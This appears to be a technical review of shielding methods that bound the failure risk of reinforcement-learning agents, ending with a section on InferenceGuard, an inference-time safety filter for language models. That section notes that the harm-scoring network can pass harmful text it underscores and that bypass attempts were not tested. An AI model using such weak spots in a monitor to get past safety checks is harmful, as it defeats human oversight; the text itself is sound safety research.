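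Early shields blocked every action that could lead to a violation, which suits a requirement that must hold with certainty. Judging actions one at a time works badly if the requirement tolerates some failures. A shield that blocks every action with a crash probability above 0.05 would never let the delivery robot take the short route, so the robot's best reward would be 6 instead of 6.67. In a longer task, the same shield would let the robot take an action with a crash probability of 0.04 at every step, and a robot that did so would probably crash within 20 steps.

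### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by tracking how much risk the agent may still take. They require the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most $p$.

1. For each state $s$, compute $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. In an unsafe state, $\beta(s)=1$.
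2. Add a risk budget $q$ to the state. The budget starts at $p$, and in state $s$ it is never below $\beta(s)$.
3. Let the agent choose a probability $x(a)$ for each action and a budget $q(s')\ge\beta(s')$ for each possible next state, but only if

$$\sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\;\le\;q .$$

The average budget after the step therefore cannot exceed the current budget. This condition resembles the local inequalities for nested formulas, but it sets an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of a lower bound on the probability of success.

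Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.05 and considers an action that leads to a state with a least risk of 0.01 with probability 0.9, and to a state with a least risk of 0.2 with probability 0.1. The action needs a budget of at least $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.2=0.029$, so the shield allows it. The agent can divide the spare 0.021 between the two states. If the riskier state receives only its minimum of 0.2, the safer one may receive up to $(0.05-0.02)/0.9\approx0.033$. If the safer state receives only its minimum of 0.01, the riskier one may receive up to 0.41.

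If the riskier state had a least risk of 0.5, the action would need 0.059, and the agent could choose it sometimes but not every time. If another action needs only 0.01, the agent may take the risky action with probability up to 0.82. For the delivery robot, the same rule allows the short route with probability 1/6, which gives the optimal reward of 6.67.

If the bound $\beta$ is too low, the agent could accept a budget that no policy can keep to. Ordinary value iteration for failure probabilities starts at zero and approaches the true values from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes upper bounds. They also require that another Bellman update would not raise any value of $\beta$. The safest action then requires a budget of at most $\beta(s)$, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

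### What the shield guarantees

Every memoryless policy in the enlarged model reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. To see why, suppose a run stops when it reaches an unsafe state, where its budget is always 1. The average budget starts at $p$ and never rises. If more than a fraction $p$ of runs stopped in unsafe states, the average would exceed $p$.

The argument does not depend on how good the policy is, so the guarantee covers an untrained neural network as well as a trained one. With a limit of 0.05, however, a robot that trains for 1,000 episodes may still crash in about 50 of them.

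A second theorem shows that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as any feasible policy, including policies that remember the whole history. If $\beta$ is only close to exact, that policy's reward is close to optimal, provided that some policy meets the requirement by some margin.

The budget also gives a policy memory that policies based on the original state lack. The machine in the earlier example breaks down with probability 0.01 at each working step and has a limit of 0.05. Each working step it survives reduces its budget, from 0.05 to 0.0404, then to 0.0307, and so on. After five steps the budget is about 0.001, enough to work a sixth step with probability 0.1. This policy has a value of 4.08, compared with 3.34 for the best memoryless policy in the original model.

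The shield requires a finite model with exact probabilities for the transitions that affect safety. The agent can learn everything else, including the rewards. In a version of Pacman, for example, the shield's model has to include the ghost but can omit the coins. Taking the product of the model with an automaton extends the method to other safety formulas, but not to requirements such as "eventually reach the goal".

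#### Tests with a known model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained shielded policies with PPO on a data-streaming task, four grid worlds and Pacman, with permitted failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.05. The Pacman safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded policies met the requirement throughout training in every environment.

In the four grid worlds, where the highest possible reward was 1, the shielded agents averaged 1 or almost 1, so the constraint barely reduced reward. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one, seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimise reward in some environments. However, the shield slowed learning where the obvious route was unsafe. In the two bridge-crossing tasks, ordinary PPO immediately learned to go straight through the danger, while the shielded agent took much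 longer to find a safe path.

### ProSh: learning the risk estimate

Without a model, the agent has to estimate from experience how much risk each action involves. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) train a critic to predict the lowest expected discounted cost achievable after each action. The agent carries a cost budget and proposes a distribution over actions, with a budget for each. The shield, called ProSh, raises any budget below the critic's estimate. If the average budget is then too high, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the agent's budget is 5, the raised budgets average 8, and the lowest estimate is 2. The shield then takes the lowest-cost action half the time and follows the proposed distribution otherwise, which brings the average down to 5.

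ProSh does not have access to the probabilities of the next states, so the agent cannot divide its spare budget among them freely. It must give each next state its estimated minimum plus the same surplus. In the earlier example, the two states would receive 0.031 and 0.221, which again average 0.05. The agent could not give the safer state 0.033, even if that would earn more reward. This restriction helps explain why the optimality theorem for ProSh covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible next state.

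#### The effect of errors in the critic

The safety theorem limits the expected discounted cost to the starting budget plus

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. A limit of 10 then guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 30. To reduce the extra term to 1, the largest error would have to be 0.005.

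Overestimating a cost makes the agent needlessly cautious, whereas underestimating it can lead the shield to approve an unsafe action. Training may favour underestimates, because an action whose risk the critic underestimates appears to earn its reward at low risk. With a table of values and enough exploration, the error converges to zero with probability one. Its size during training is unknown, however, so the designer cannot use the formula to determine how much cost the current policy might incur.

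The printed rule also has a small error, because it discounts the current step's cost, which should count in full, when comparing the cost of the proposed actions with the budget. With $\gamma_c=0.99$ and an exact critic, a budget of 9.9 therefore permits an action that immediately costs 10. Starting with a budget of $\gamma_c d$ instead of the limit $d$ would correct this.

Even with a perfect critic, ProSh bounds only an expected discounted cost, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the probability of ever failing.

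#### Tests against Lagrangian methods

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, using three training runs per task. Two of the five, TD3-Lagrangian and a variant that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller, add a cost penalty to an actor–critic method.

In the two tasks that limited a robot's speed, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The controller-based method performed comparably in one of them, and both Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in the other. In the two circling tasks, ProSh stayed within the limit after a few initial steps, whereas both Lagrangian methods exceeded it. In the circling task with the simpler robot, the Lagrangian methods earned no more reward despite exceeding the limit.

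The two tasks in which a robot had to reach goals among hazards were harder. The Lagrangian methods far exceeded the cost limit. ProSh kept its average cost below the limit, but the variation between training runs extended above it, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues class ProSh as unsafe for one of these tasks. Two other algorithms earned more reward than ProSh in both tasks, but with more violations. The only reliably safe algorithm in these tasks earned very little reward.

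### Robust shielding: planning for the worst plausible model

A designer can also use data to bound the transition probabilities and plan for the worst case within them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) samples each action repeatedly in a simulator and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition probability. The shield then applies the budget rule to the least favourable probabilities in these intervals.

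Suppose the action in the earlier example leads to the riskier state in 2 of 20 trials. The 95% interval for that probability runs from 0.012 to 0.317. In the worst case the action requires a budget of 0.070, so an agent with a budget of 0.05 cannot choose it every time. If the action leads there in 10 of 100 trials, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.176, the required budget falls to 0.043, and the shield allows the action. The safer state may then receive a budget of at most 0.018, compared with 0.033 when the probabilities are known. With more data, the agent recovers some of the reward lost to caution.

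These figures use 95% confidence for a single interval, but the guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once. A model with 1,000 uncertain transitions would need 99.995% confidence in each for 95% confidence overall. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits meets the requirement in the real system. The overall confidence level is the chance that the whole shield is valid, and is separate from the permitted probability of failure.

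Sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If every state might have a tiny probability of leading to a crash, then in the worst case the robot is certain to crash eventually, and no shield can guarantee otherwise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum value for every nonzero probability. Yang and colleagues list knowing such a minimum as one way around their impossibility result.

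The reward lost by using estimated probabilities is also bounded, and the bound shrinks as the intervals narrow. In its undiscounted form, the bound depends on how long a run can take to reach either failure or permanent safety. The general estimate of this time can be very large, for example $10^{11}$ steps when the combined model has ten states and the smallest-probability term is 0.1. The reward bound may then be almost uninformative, but the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

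#### Tests with estimated models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested variants of the streaming, grid-world and Pacman tasks with from 10 to 20,000 samples per state–action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, but with too few samples the worst-case risk was too high to build one. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield built from a known model.

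With small samples, a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but often failed to meet the safety requirement. The comparison did not include a Lagrangian method, so it does not show how much reward robust shielding gains or loses relative to penalty methods.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete all 15 without a failure in 46% of tests, so the theorem is the main evidence that the robust shields are safe. The theorem applies only once the shield is in place, so if the designer collected the samples on a real robot instead of in a simulator, the robot would need separate protection during collection.

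### Recovery-based shielding

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a backup policy to avoid choosing a budget for every possible next state. Its method, RecReg, handles regular safety properties, for which a finite automaton can detect every violation. One example, from the submarine game Seaquest, is "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps".

RecReg trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates how likely a violation is if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy forever. If this probability is below the allowance $\epsilon_t$ for step $t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

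The allowances must add up to at most the permitted failure probability $\epsilon$. One suitable series is $\epsilon_t=6\epsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$, where $\pi\approx 3.14$. For $\epsilon=0.05$, it gives 0.0304 at the first step, 0.0076 at the second and 0.0034 at the third. The action that needed a budget of 0.029 would be acceptable at the first step but not at the second.

This simpler rule can reduce the reward. The delivery robot could take the long route, with a risk of 0.02, but never the short one, so it would earn 6. If the designer instead divided 0.05 evenly over ten steps, each step would be allowed a risk of 0.005, so the shield would block the long route too. The robot would then wait and earn nothing.

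#### A gap in the safety proof

Goodall and Belardinelli state that the shielded policy violates the property with probability at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's risk is below $\epsilon$ from every starting state. Their proof includes the risk of actions chosen by the task policy, but not the risk of backup actions taken before the task policy's last action.

Suppose a robot must first cross a road, with an unavoidable crash probability of 0.045. This exceeds the first allowance, so the backup policy makes the crossing. At the second step, the shield allows a task action with a risk of 0.0075. The total risk is $0.045+0.955\times0.0075\approx0.052$, above the limit of 0.05. The total risk is never more than the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, so the designer could keep the guarantee by making this bound at most $\epsilon$.

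In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli use a running budget instead of a fixed series. After each action, they subtract only the probability of an immediate violation and rescale the rest to account for survival. This budget can also permit too much risk. In the earlier example with a budget of 0.05, neither next state is a violation, so the budget remains 0.05. In the riskier state, the backup policy takes over and fails with probability 0.2. In the safer state, the agent may still take a total risk of almost 0.05. The overall risk can therefore approach $0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.05=0.065$. Probabilistic shielding prevents this by reducing the safer state's budget to 0.033.

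#### Three levels of knowledge

RecReg can calculate the risks from a known model, estimate a model from experience, or train a critic to predict the risks directly. The last two versions assume a finite horizon $H$ long enough to reveal every unacceptable action. If $H$ is too short, the shield can miss a small risk per step that adds up over a long run, as in the earlier 44-step example.

For the estimated model, the guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has visited every state–action pair about $(H/\epsilon')^2|S|$ times, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, where $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk estimate. With 400 states, a horizon of 30 and a permitted error of 0.01, this is 3.6 billion visits to each pair. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure grows at every step by the same probability of a mistaken check, so the theorem gives no guarantee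 over an unlimited number of steps.

In all three versions, the task policy's value estimates provably converge to the best values possible under the shield's restrictions. The convergence theorem requires nonnegative rewards because the method assigns blocked actions a value of 0, which would rank them above any permitted actions with negative values. For the version with a learned critic, the theorem applies in the limit of training and does not ensure that early policies are safe.

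#### Measured reward and safety

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RecReg on small models. The table gives the average return, followed by the measured probability of satisfying the safety property.

| Environment | Required safety | Probabilistic shield, known model | RecReg, known model | RecReg, learned critic | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −26.0 / 0.990 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −21.7 / 0.961 | −25.0 / 0.990 |
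| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.978 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 0.00 / 0.959 |
| Colour Bomb | 0.99 | 19.0 / 0.985 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 26.5 / 0.979 | 19.1 / 0.968 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.993 | 1.00 / 0.997 | 0.91 / 0.894 | 0.98 / 0.891 |

With a known model, RecReg earned more reward than the probabilistic shield in all four environments, although only the probabilistic shield is optimal in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to its larger action space, which makes good policies harder to learn. Its measured safety of 0.985 in Colour Bomb is within the reported uncertainty of the required 0.99.

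The learned critic was much less reliable in Mini Pacman, where the policy failed in 10.6% of episodes when the limit was 1%. Of the nine tasks in the main comparison, average safety reached the required level in five with the learned critic, five with the estimated model, three with PPO-Lagrangian, and four with a related Lagrangian method.

A version for larger problems estimates the risk by simulating runs in a neural network that has learned to predict the environment. In Seaquest, with a property that covered surfacing, oxygen and enemies, it scored 3,140 with a violation rate of 0.00044. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of network scored 706 with a violation rate of 0.00098. These tests used an allowance of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 270 over an episode of 27,000 steps, so the safety theorem does not apply.

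The trade-off between safety and reward is clearer in two robot-navigation tasks. In the first, RecReg's violation rate was 91% lower than the unconstrained agent's, and its return was 22% lower (17.3 versus 22.2). The Lagrangian method had a return of 19.1 but more than twice RecReg's violation rate. In the second task, where the robot is harder to steer, RecReg reduced violations by 96% and return by 57%.

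### Text generation with a safety budget

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The paper treats writing a response as a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). One cost measures how poorly the finished response does its task, and another measures harmful content as the text develops. The discounted harm cost of a response must stay within a budget $d$ with probability one.

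The method adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state. If the next token has a harm cost of $c_t$, the budget changes according to

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor $\gamma$ expresses it in terms of costs at the next step. Harm costs are never negative, so a response that has used up its budget cannot regain any of it. The planner assigns an infinite task cost to any state with no budget left, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP without a separate constraint.

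If this new problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem assumes that a safe way to respond exists and that the planner has found an optimal policy.

#### The practical algorithm

InferenceGuard, the system that Ji and colleagues tested, only approximates such a policy. It leaves the language model unchanged, samples several continuations, keeps those with the best scores and repeats. A small neural network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how well it will do its task. The network learns from the original language model's responses, so it does not directly estimate what an optimal policy could achieve.

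The algorithm accepts a partial response as safe if the network gives it a probability above 0.5 of finishing within the budget, so a continuation with a 40% predicted risk of exceeding the budget can pass. When the response is complete, the algorithm checks whether it stayed within the budget and gives unsafe candidates a large finite penalty. The penalty helps only if at least one candidate is safe. If none is, the algorithm samples more varied candidates next, but a limited search can still fail to find a safe one.

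#### Measured safety

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with two seven-billion-parameter language models, using a budget of 10. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, so about 9% violated a constraint that an optimal policy would always meet under the theorem. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, all responses stayed within the budget. If the test used all 3,400 prompts in the test set, we can be 95% confident that this model's failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.09%.

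The comparison included Lagrangian versions of several methods that select or guide responses without retraining the model. Some had reasonable average costs, but none kept every response within the budget. These versions also tended to be too cautious with responses that were already safe, which reduced their reward. With Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard earned the highest reward of all the methods tested.

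Another neural network supplied the harm costs, so a response counts as "safe" here if that network gave it a total cost of at most 10. A harmful response that the network scores too low would count as safe even if the planner solved the MDP exactly. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to future work.
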